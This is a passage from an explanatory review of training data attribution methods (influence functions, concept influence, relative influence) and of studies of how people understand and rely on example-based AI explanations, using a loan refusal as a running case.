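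Defenders of influence functions can also argue that the model really did learn from the odd-looking examples, and that it is a mistake to expect a model to learn as a person would, by reading a statement and remembering it. Sindlinger and colleagues give some support to this view with their finding that most of the top-ranked sentences without the target pattern were related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself".

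The best evidence comes from a Yale study published a month earlier, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026). Dai, Zhou and colleagues trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and looked at 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they ranked the sentences by influence, set aside those that contained the pattern, and deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data. They then retrained the models from the same starting parameters with the remaining sentences in the same order.

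Accuracy fell more for every pattern in every model than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the queries lowered accuracy less. Deleting one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by a median of only 0.3.

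The deleted sentences were only slightly closer in vocabulary to the queries than random ones, but by the researchers' measure they shared a median of 4.7 times as much grammatical structure with the pattern. For one pattern, a model had to choose between "this sketch" and "this sketches", and an influential sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products." In that sentence, "those" agrees with "products" in the same way, but the sentence counted as indirect because "products" wasn't on the benchmark's list of nouns.

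Whether evidence counts as indirect depends a good deal on how researchers define it, so some of the apparent difference between the two studies is a difference in labels. One of the Yale patterns requires a reflexive pronoun to agree with a subject that contains a clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counted as indirect evidence because its subject has no such clause. The same sentence would have counted as direct evidence in the Copenhagen study, whose filter looked only for reflexive pronouns.

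Dai and colleagues make it hard to dismiss unfamiliar-looking examples as noise. However, they deleted 60,000 sentences at once, so their result doesn't show that any particular ten at the top of a list had a noticeable effect. Accuracy also tended to fall most on patterns that the models had barely learned. On one type of question, models trained on all the data were right only 31% of the time, so the deletions may have disrupted a few superficial heuristics rather than knowledge of grammar.

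The argument from indirect evidence also needs a limit, because someone could use it to excuse any list of examples. If a page about orchestras and a podcast about comics both count as indirect evidence, no result could show that a method had failed. Dai and colleagues avoided this by testing their sentences in retraining and checking that the damage affected only the right pattern. Without such a test, calling a strange example indirect evidence is only a guess.

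Even well-tested indirect evidence may not help the translator much. The bank's model might have learned to give self-employed applicants lower scores partly from thousands of employed borrowers who repaid, because they make others look risky by comparison. Those records would be part of the cause, but if the bank showed her ten of them, she would reasonably wonder what they had to do with her.

### Twelve methods and their lists

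If influence were a single well-defined quantity that every method measured with some error, good methods would produce similar lists. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They compared 12 methods: four based on gradients, three on the model's internal activity, two on outside embedding models, and three on shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension and tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random documents.

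They measured agreement in two main ways. They calculated the rank correlation between the full lists that two methods produced for the same query. They also took random pairs of documents and checked how well one method's scores predicted which document the other would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time.

Methods from different families showed little agreement. The correlation between gradient methods and embeddings was close to zero. In the test on pairs, accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods in the same family, and the only combinations from different families to exceed 65% paired shared words with embeddings. The pattern changed little from one base model to another. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods within a family can partly replace each other but are poor substitutes for methods from other families.

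Methods within the gradient family agree less than that conclusion suggests. Simple gradient similarity and the influence function with a Hessian had a negligible rank correlation, although each predicted the other's choices between pairs well. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents, but their test fits a separate rule for each query, and that rule can reverse the order of the scores. If two methods rank the same documents in opposite orders for some queries, the positive and negative correlations will cancel out on average while the predictions stay accurate. For the translator, the loans that one method ranked as hurting her most would then be at the bottom of the other method's list.

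The low correlations could also have a less worrying explanation. Most of 1,000 random documents have little to do with any given query, and two methods can order the irrelevant documents completely differently while ranking the same few at the top. Schoenegger and Roth also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, and the two embedding models were again the only methods in the same family that clearly agreed. Their study compared the methods with each other and not with retraining, so it didn't test which method was right.

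They also read 60 comparisons to see where the lists differed. Standard phrases that appeared in many prompts often misled the shared-word methods. The gradient, internal-activity and embedding methods sometimes grouped documents by behaviour, so that refusals of dangerous requests appeared alongside statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the model is declining to do something or describing its own limits.

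A person who receives one list therefore needs to know which family of methods produced it. A similarity method would show the translator ten loans that resemble her application, while a gradient method would show her, roughly, ten that pushed the model towards refusing her. Both lists could be correct and have no loan in common, and she couldn't tell from the printed records which kind she had. The bank could also pick the method whose list suits it best.

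Two methods from the same family can share errors, so agreement between their lists is weaker support than it seems. An embedding search and a gradient method both ranking the same loan near the top is better evidence, though a loan that appears on only one list may still have mattered.

### Scoring examples against a concept

The top-ranked examples can be irrelevant partly because the query is too specific. An influence function explains why a model produced one exact string of words, but most people want to know about something more general, such as why the model was cruel or why it refuses self-employed applicants. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) changes the query to match these broader questions.

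When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, so that the activations point further that way when the text has more of it. If a(x) stands for the activations at one layer for a text x, and v is the direction for malice, the strength of malice in the text is the dot product v · a(x). Kowal and colleagues put the gradient of this quantity where the influence function has the gradient of the query's loss:

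∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score estimates how much a training example z strengthened the trait in the reply x, rather than how much it raised the probability of the reply's particular words.

In one example, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary replies and extreme opinions. When asked how to get revenge, the model recommended an illegally bought weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The team grouped the influential examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can label. The standard influence function ranked groups labelled with legal terms, tax relief and cooking highly. The concept version instead highly ranked groups on slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the extreme half of the data.

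Retraining experiments by Kowal and colleagues support this. They used four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless examples and half bad ones. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one set, dangerous medical advice in another, and insecure code and wrong arithmetic solutions in the other two. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another AI model rate how malicious its replies were. On all four sets, removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence reduced malice more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence. Training on only the highest-scoring examples made the model more malicious than training on the full set. For insecure code, the malice rating was about 1 out of 100 with the full set and about ten times that with the selected examples.

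The two methods chose noticeably different examples. Their scores had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the sets and a lower one on the medical set. This is a large difference, given that the methods used the same Hessian approximation and training gradients and differed only in the query.

The advantage of concept influence shrinks in other settings. On a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, where only 2% to 3% of the examples were toxic, it did slightly worse than ordinary influence when the team kept only a very small share of the data, and better when they kept more than 10%. A much simpler filter did best. It measures how strongly each training example points in the direction of malice, without gradients or a Hessian, and took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that this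 filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its malice rating was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

The simple filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic set. Training on enough wrong sums made the model more malicious, but a wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so a filter that checks for signs of malice can't detect it. Gradients can detect the effect because they measure how an example changes the model. Concept influence is most worth its extra computation in this case, although readers are also least likely to recognise the examples as relevant here.

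Choosing a concept also partly determines which examples rank highest. If the bank scored its loans against a direction for self-employment, self-employed borrowers would probably fill the top of the list even if the translator's debts had decided her case. The influence scores only rank training examples by their effect on the chosen concept, so someone first has to show by other means that the concept played a part in the decision.

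There may also be no short list of examples that first taught the model the concept. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that networks still learned a concept after the researchers removed the examples that seemed most important to it, and that no small subset was critical. Kowal and colleagues worked with fine-tuning data, which may mostly strengthen a concept the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, their method could identify the few hundred replies that made a chat model malicious, even though the model learned what malice is from a vast amount of ordinary text.

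## What a list of training examples leaves unexplained

Suppose the bank's influence scores are faithful and the four defaulted loans at the top of the list are relevant. The translator may still feel that nobody has explained the refusal, because she could be asking any of four questions:

1. How did the model come to score people like her this way?
2. How does it calculate her score now?
3. What in her application mattered?
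4. Was the refusal justified?

Influence scores explain only how the model came to behave as it does. Training on the four defaults lowered her score, which would rise if the model were retrained without them.

The model could have learned different rules from the same four loans. It might subtract points from every self-employed applicant, only from those who have been in business for less than two years, or only from those who also have large debts. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an understandable pattern in the influential data doesn't establish that the model depends on the data for that reason.

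The list also doesn't show which parts of her application mattered. If she is self-employed and heavily in debt, as the four borrowers were, she can't tell which of the two counted against her. The difference matters because she can pay off a debt more easily than change her type of work.

The refusal could be unfair even if all four records are accurate. Whether it was justified depends on facts outside the list, such as how often the model is wrong about self-employed borrowers, and on what the bank owes its applicants.

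### The case against post-hoc explanation

Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers used the word "interpretable" for several different things. It could mean that a person can work through the whole model by hand, that each of its parts has a meaning, or that experts understand the training procedure well. A post-hoc explanation need not meet any of these conditions. It offers useful information about a trained model, often without revealing how the model works. Lipton classed explanation by example as post-hoc and compared it to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment.

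Lipton worries most that people will choose explanations because audiences like them. People already do this, for instance when a university attributes a decision to an applicant's "leadership" when it reflects racial or gender discrimination. Researchers who propose a post-hoc method should therefore state a clear objective and show that the method achieves it.

Influence scores pass this test better than most post-hoc explanations. Feature highlighting often produces a heat map without a definite prediction, and some of these maps barely change when someone randomises the model's parameters. An influence score predicts what would happen if the model were trained on different data, and anyone with the data, the training program and enough computing power can check it. But this advantage disappears if the bank picks the loans that the translator is most likely to accept.

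Lipton also suggests that for a decision to be contestable, its explanation must rest on claims that someone could prove false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. An influence list partly meets this condition. If a clerk had miscoded a loan, the translator could disprove the claim "This borrower defaulted", and the bank could then retrain the model. But she couldn't use the list to challenge the rule that the model learned from accurate records.

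*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) goes further and argues for models that people can understand from the start. Rudin describes most explanations as simpler models that imitate a black box, and argues that they must be wrong somewhere because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history.

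This argument doesn't carry over directly to influence, because a list of loans isn't an imitation of the bank's model. Influence scores describe how the model depends on its data, so even if they were perfect, the bank would still need the model to assess applicants. The scores can be wrong, but their error can be measured by retraining the model.

Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much is harder to answer. In one example, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a flute. The maps show which parts of the photograph the network uses but not how it uses them. Similarly, listing the four defaults shows which records moved the translator's score but not how the model now uses what it learned from them.

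Rudin's most important point for the bank is that it may not need a black box. Rudin finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features such as income and debts. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize. That model was additive, meaning it adds up a separate contribution from each feature. With a model like that, the translator could see how many points she had lost for her short trading history.

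Rudin acknowledges that such models take more expertise and harder computation to build, and that a company that sells predictions may lose its profits if anyone can copy the formula. The models also don't show why a short trading history takes off 15 points rather than 5. To find out, the bank would still need to examine the past loans, and influence scores are most reliable on simple models like this one. Rudin's argument therefore gives the bank a good reason to replace its black box, but not to stop computing influence. It helps less with the reply about shutdown, since nobody has built a chat model that a person could work through by hand.

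### Why this instead of that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to ask what people want from an explanation. They usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another they had expected (the "foil", in Miller's term). They expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list. They find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a reason why it holds. An explanation such as "Four borrowers like you defaulted" is close to a generalisation without that reason.

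The foil determines which causes belong in the answer. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) uses the example of a program that identifies birds. If someone asks why it didn't call a bird a magpie, citing the bird's beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't help, because a magpie has those too. A good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. Focusing on the contrast can make explaining easier. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that one needs to understand only the difference between two cases, not every cause of either. However, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher Ruben's doubt that causal explanations are always contrastive.

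If the translator asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, an influence list is already contrastive. In *AIDE* (2024), Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues prove that when a model chooses between two outcomes with the usual loss function, multiplying every training example's influence on one outcome by the same negative number gives its influence on the other. The loans that most supported "will default" are therefore the ones that most opposed "will repay".

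But she may want to know why the bank lent to her neighbour, an employee with the same income, and not to her. A past loan that lowered both their scores equally doesn't help explain that difference, however high it ranks on her own list. The bank would have to subtract each loan's influence on one applicant's score from its influence on the other's, and it can do that only if it knows which comparison she wants.

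### The influence that a short list omits

A list of ten examples may cover very little of the total influence. Suppose each of the four defaults lowered the translator's credit score by 1.5 points, or 6 points together. Suppose also that, of the other 49,996 loans, 30,000 lowered it by 0.001 points each and the rest raised it by 0.001 points each. Together, these other loans lowered the score by 30 points and raised it by about 20. The four defaults are by far the most influential loans, yet they account for only 6 of the 36 points of downward influence, or 17%. A reader of the list would naturally assume that they accounted for most of that influence.

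Real scores can be similarly spread out. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) measured how training samples influenced one type of component in small language models, and found that the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. For the bank, 10% would be 5,000 loans.

An obvious remedy is to report the share of influence that the list covers. If s(i) is the score of example i, the coverage of a list of k examples is

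Σ |s(i)| for the k listed examples ÷ Σ |s(i)| for all examples

In the invented case this is 6/56, or 11%. The calculation is easy once the bank has scored every loan, but a language model's developer can't do it if they have searched only a fraction of the training text. The calculation also ignores interactions between examples.

Estimation errors are a further problem. If the 49,996 small scores were just random errors of plus or minus 0.001 points, their absolute values would still add up to 50, and the coverage would still be 11%. But their signed total would be only around 0.2 points up or down, because independent errors mostly cancel, whereas the small effects in the example add up to 10 points down. The bank should therefore report signed totals too, preferably for groups that she would recognise, such as all self-employed borrowers who defaulted.

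### Which part of an example mattered

A training example usually has many features, and its influence score doesn't show which of them affected the model's output. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) combines influence with feature highlighting to identify them. The method measures how similar the gradient of a training image is to that of the query, then calculates how much a slight change to each pixel of the training image would change this similarity. This produces a heat map of the training image instead of the query. If a training photograph shows a dog and a person, the map highlights the dog when the query is a picture of a dog, and the person when it is a picture of a person.

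Their most convincing experiment involved a fault that standard highlighting can't find. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows, after adding a red square to the corner of the training images of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often mistook sheep without the square for cows. When the researchers applied a standard highlighting method to one of these mistakes, it mostly marked the sheep, since the picture had no square. Their method found training images of sheep with the square and highlighted the square.

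They also tested the maps on 1,000 pairs of small images. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaced the rest with an average colour, and trained the finished network on the altered image for one step. The loss on the query fell by 0.08 when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%. The researchers had held these images back from training, so the result shows how one step of training on an image affects the finished network, but not how images affected the network during its original training.

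A loan record should be easier to analyse than a photograph because its fields are labelled. The bank could recalculate each past default's influence score with a different type of work, then with smaller debts, and see which change reduced the default's influence on the translator's result more. That would show which fields of the old records mattered, but the bank would still have to vary the translator's own application to learn which of its fields mattered.

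In text, scoring parts of documents can also make an intervention work where scoring whole documents fails. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model with 160 million parameters less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

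The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and odd words in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised small clusters of high-scoring words, about 2% of the total, during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. They also subtracted the influence on non-toxic text, so not all of the improvement came from the finer scoring.

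### Outliers that rank high for every query

An unusual or mislabelled record can change a model so much that it affects nearly every output. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 queries to an image classifier. They found only 2,279 different images, many of which the classifier misclassified. In another test, a network correctly identified the surname Vasyukov as Russian, but the top-ranked training examples were Russian names it had mistaken for Japanese. If the bank's data included one enormous miscoded loan, the bank might cite that loan as an explanation to every applicant it refused.

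Relative influence, or RelatIF, divides an example's influence score by the size of the change it makes to the model as a whole:

relative influence = s(z) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖

The vertical bars stand for the length of the vector of parameter changes. An outlier has a large score but also a large divisor, so it moves down the ranking. With this change, the 10,000 queries produced 8,264 different top images, and the names nearest to Vasyukov were Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

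Barshan and colleagues also checked the effect by retraining a simple digit classifier. Removing the example ranked highest by ordinary influence raised the loss on the query by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for the example ranked highest by relative influence. But removing the latter changed the model's losses on the training data only about a tenth as much. Relative influence therefore finds examples that affect the query a little less but are far more specific to it.

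As with TrackStar's normalised scores, the drawback is that examples are no longer ranked by the effect of deleting them, so a miscoded loan that did push the translator below the cutoff could appear too low in the list to be noticed. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist looking for faults may want both lists, and the translator could use both too.

Nematov and colleagues object that relative influence can hide useful outliers, particularly when the query is unusual. Their method, AIDE, favours examples that resemble the query and differ from each other, whether or not they are outliers. It then sorts them into four groups by their outcome and the direction of their influence. For the translator, who is predicted to default, the groups would be as follows.

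| Group | Past loans in it | How they affected her |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Defaulted and lowered her score | They made people like her look risky |
| Support by contrast | Repaid and lowered her score | They made her look risky by comparison |
| Oppose | Repaid and raised her score | They made people like her look safe |
| Oppose by contrast | Defaulted and raised her score | They made her look safe by comparison |

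This is much more informative than a single ranking, since she can see the loans that counted in her favour. However, AIDE chooses which groups to show according to whether the user considers the prediction correct, wrong or ambiguous. If the user considers it correct, AIDE shows only the two groups that support it. A bank that considered its refusal correct would therefore show her only the loans that counted against her.

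In their experiments, Nematov and colleagues filtered out examples with little influence, then selected from the rest using a weight of 0.8 for similarity and 0.2 for influence. The final list looks relevant partly because the method favors similar examples, so it is weaker evidence that the model itself relied on that similarity.

### Tracing a part of the model to its data

None of these improvements reveals how the model calculates its output. Mechanistic interpretability studies that directly, and Chen, Luo and Pan connect it to training data by scoring each training sample for its influence on one component of a model. They choose a function f that measures how well the component does its job, and replace the query's loss with it:

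−∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The score uses gradients and a Hessian computed only over the component's own parameters. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight would help the component perform its function better.

They applied this mainly to induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The top-ranked samples were full of repetition, and included LaTeX and XML code and a nonsense string that repeated "Aczg". The researchers then retrained models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Removing at most 10% of the samples, chosen by score, delayed or weakened the heads' growth, and duplicating those samples sped it up. Removing or duplicating random samples made almost no difference.

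This partly answers two of the translator's questions, because it connects what a component does now to the data that shaped it. But the samples mainly affected how soon the heads formed. The heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without them, and they kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in a stretch of training. So a developer might not be able to prevent a behaviour by deleting its top-ranked sources.

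The method also requires someone to have already found the component and worked out what it does. Induction heads are among the best-understood parts of language models, and whatever produced the reply about shutdown would be much harder to isolate. The researchers also applied their method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the top-ranked texts and didn't retrain those models. Their scores also leave out how data can affect a component by changing other components that feed into it.

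### Models built so that outputs can be traced

A developer can instead choose a model that predicts directly from training examples. The bank could find the 50 past loans most similar to the translator's and use the share that were repaid as its estimate of her chance of repaying. The estimate would depend only on the outcomes of those 50 loans. Deleting one would bring in the next most similar loan and change the estimate by at most 2 percentage points. However, the bank would have to decide what counts as similar, and its estimates might be less accurate.

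Rudin describes a neural network that classifies photographs of birds in a similar way. During training, it selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and classifies the photograph using a weighted sum of those scores. Because the network calculates its answer from the prototypes and their weights, they show which parts of the picture it used and how. These networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on, but harder to train.

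A prototype isn't necessarily an influential example in this field's sense. The network learned to judge resemblance from thousands of other photographs, and if the developer deleted the sparrow and retrained, the network might choose another sparrow and give the same answer. Dai and Gifford's ensembles are better suited to testing this dependence because they let researchers switch off every component trained on a given image, but they require many separately trained components.

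Developers can also keep better records of how they prepared the data. *From XAI to XEE* (Missier, Torlone and colleagues, 2025) combines influence scores with a log of every change to every training record. The researchers demonstrate this on a small network that predicts which *Titanic* passengers survived. For one query, the top-ranked record belonged to a girl whose age was missing from the original data, and the log showed that a program had filled it in. Missier and colleagues don't try to establish why her record ranked so high. But if one of the four defaulters had left the length of their trading history blank, and the bank's software had filled in a guess, a log like this would give the translator a specific reason to dispute the refusal.

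## How people understand and use the examples

Suppose the bank's model only makes recommendations, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The officer sees the translator's application, the recommendation to refuse it, and the four defaulted loans that lowered her score. Researchers studying such situations measure three outcomes. The officer may like the explanation, because it seems clear or makes the model seem trustworthy. The officer may get better at predicting the model, for instance by correctly guessing that it would approve the same application from an employee. Or the officer may make better decisions, approving more applicants who would repay and fewer who wouldn't.

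### Liking, predicting and deciding

People can usually tell whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it is correct, so a useless explanation can still be popular. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even if the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Four random loans might therefore reassure the officer about as well as the four that lowered the score.

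*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, found a similar mismatch between the features of an explanation that predicted whether the AI was right and the features that made people trust it. Some studies measure outcomes other than understanding. Kwari, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) studied whether telling consumers about the role of humans in a system's training data affects their intention to buy the system, and a person can decide to buy a product without understanding it any better.

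Predicting the model's output is a harder test, because the person's prediction can be wrong. *FastIF* (2020) describes a version of this test that used a second model in place of a person. The researchers trained the second model on modified data, then trained it a little more on the examples that most influenced one of the first model's outputs. They measured whether this helped it predict that output, and repeated the test for 20 outputs. This can show whether the examples contain useful information about the first model. But the second model learns from an example by adjusting its parameters, and a loan officer reading four records may not extract the same information.

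Predicting the model also does not guarantee better decisions. An officer who always knows what the model will recommend still has to recognise when the recommendation is wrong. Over-reliance means giving up a correct judgment because of incorrect advice, and under-reliance means failing to adopt correct advice. If an explanation makes people agree with the AI more often, it could be reducing under-reliance, increasing over-reliance, or both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these outcomes, therefore lists rates of agreement separately from measures of appropriate reliance.

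### What model developers wanted

In a study first posted in September 2024, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed six developers and four users of AI systems, mostly in health care and human resources, about what they wanted from training data attribution. None of them knew of the method. Two people who used chatbots in human resources had little interest in training data, and one user in health care was curious about how the system worked but had no time to look into it. The developers were much more interested because faulty data often made their models fail.

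The researchers then surveyed 31 model developers. Each imagined working for a company with two apps, one that identified birds and one that scored credit. For each app, they saw a mistake made by a real model and adjusted a tool to show whichever training data would best help them understand it. They could choose:

- whether influence meant the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight
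- whether to measure the effect on the loss, on the probability of the correct answer or on the probability of the answer the model gave
- how many examples to see, from one to ten

On the first choice, 39% of the answers favoured extra weight, 38% removal and 23% a changed label. Just under half favoured measuring the effect on the loss. None of these differences was statistically significant. The preference for groups of examples was much clearer. In 64% of the answers the developers asked for ten examples, the most the tool allowed, and nobody asked for fewer than three. No developer chose the combination used in the standard influence score, which estimates how removing one example would change the loss.

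The developers' comments help explain this. They usually began with a guess about what had caused the mistake, and wanted data that would help them test that guess or fix the problem. Many suspected that the training set lacked variety and wanted to add to it, but an influence score can only rank examples already in it. If the bank has lent to very few self-employed people, the records its developer most needs may be missing from the dataset. The developers also wanted groups of examples varied enough to give an overview of the error and small enough to inspect. Some wanted to analyse similar mistakes together, and some worried that fixing one mistake would change the model's behaviour elsewhere.

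Researchers, by contrast, have mostly worked on faster and more accurate ways to estimate the effect of removing a single example. This work is useful because the developers also wanted reliable scores. But the bank could have a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one loan record and still not know which records to collect.

The survey measured what developers preferred, not whether they could repair a model more quickly. Nguyen and colleagues recruited a small number of developers through contacts and social media. Some simply tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model's performance most. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers have neglected some tasks developers care about, but weak evidence that any particular kind of list would help with them.

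### Songs that resemble the output

A person who uses a music generator may copy an existing artist without knowing it. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) proposed to reduce this risk by comparing embeddings of audio clips to find the training songs that most resemble a generated piece. They ran a listening experiment to check whether this measure agreed with human judgments of similarity.

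That experiment tests whether the songs sound alike, not whether one influenced the other. *Subjective Listening Evaluation Examples*, a companion page to the study, says that output very similar to a training clip was "presumably" influenced by it. Dai and Gifford's tests on images give reason to doubt this, because their models could often produce the same resemblance without the matching image.

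A user who only wants to avoid copying may not need to know which songs influenced a generated piece. If the piece sounds very close to an existing song, the user may want to change it whichever recordings the generator learned from. A list of similar songs could therefore be useful even if it doesn't help determine who contributed to the piece.

### Similar past loans

The experiment closest to the loan officer's situation comes from Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They recruited 288 people online, most with little experience approving loans. Each participant judged eight real loan applications as practice with feedback, then eight more without feedback, earning a small bonus for each correct decision in the second set.

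The participants were divided into six groups of 48. One group had no AI assistance. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation:

- the three most similar loans in the training data, with the differences from the current application highlighted
- how much each feature of the application contributed to the prediction
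- an if-then rule that led to the prediction
- three counterfactuals, or altered versions of the application that would have changed the prediction

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Counterfactuals came closest to a significant effect. The odds of a correct decision were about 50% higher with them than with no AI (p = 0.015), but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. The similar loans showed no sign of an effect. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but its results give a bank no reason to expect a large one.

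Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their effects. People shown counterfactuals found their explanations harder to understand than people shown feature contributions did, yet counterfactuals had the most promising results. Eleven people said the similar loans were easy to understand and made it fast to compare applications, while another eleven said the loans lacked detail and were hard to trust fully. One participant who said the explanation made deciding easy was also "not sure about their reliability".

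The AI's stated confidence had a much larger effect than any of the explanations. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would agree with the AI, even though it was right on only two of the four high-confidence loans. The researchers deliberately included many mistakes, so the AI was right on five of the eight loans (63%), compared with 83% in its ordinary test. This made over-reliance easier to detect, but it also meant that the AI was less accurate than participants had been told.

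Other experiments that Cau and Spano review had mixed results. In a 2023 experiment on predicting incomes, when the AI was right, people who saw its predictions with examples were more accurate than people without AI. In a stock-trading experiment from the same year, people who saw examples were more likely to follow the AI's incorrect, high-confidence predictions than people who saw feature-based or rule-based explanations. Examples may be especially persuasive in such cases because a few similar past outcomes look like independent support for the prediction.

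Cau and Spano chose the similar loans in their experiment by distance, picking those with the closest values for income, loan size and so on, so these were not an influence list either. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same kind of explanation in a test with language models as simulated participants, and describes the two nearest neighbours as coming from "the training data that the AI learned from". That is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that these two cases produced the prediction.

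### Following advice that is wrong

Experiments with other kinds of AI assistance show why a persuasive explanation can do harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but had no significant effect when it was wrong. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

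Giving reasons doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's correct suggestions but less likely to reject its incorrect ones. Novices followed the AI more than experts did, which made them more accurate overall but also made them over-rely on it more when it was wrong. In most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

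AI help can still improve decisions overall when people over-rely on it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviews of default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a claim. Reviewers with AI help generally did better than unaided reviewers or the AI alone, because they gained more from correct advice than they lost from incorrect advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, wrong advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. But when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, they misled more than 10% of the teams that had been right at first.

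*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) offers a mathematical model that helps to explain when advice does harm. A person and an AI each have evidence about a yes-or-no question, and the person decides by whether this sum is positive or negative:

w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of how strongly the person's evidence and the AI's evidence favour one answer, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the person gives them. If the person and the AI share some evidence, simply adding ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ counts the shared part twice. The most accurate decisions may come from the person and the AI together, the person alone or the AI alone, depending on how capable the AI is and how much the evidence overlaps.

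Although this model isn't about lists of training examples, it suggests that such lists could lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the loan officer starts with even odds that the translator will default. The AI's evidence makes default three times as likely as repayment, but the officer has seen a long contract with a reliable client, which makes repayment four times as likely as default. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of default are 3 to 4, and the officer should expect her to repay. Now suppose the officer reads about the four defaulted borrowers and doubles the odds of default, to 6 to 4. The officer now expects her to default, although the AI's prediction already reflected those four loans.

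### Describing the whole dataset

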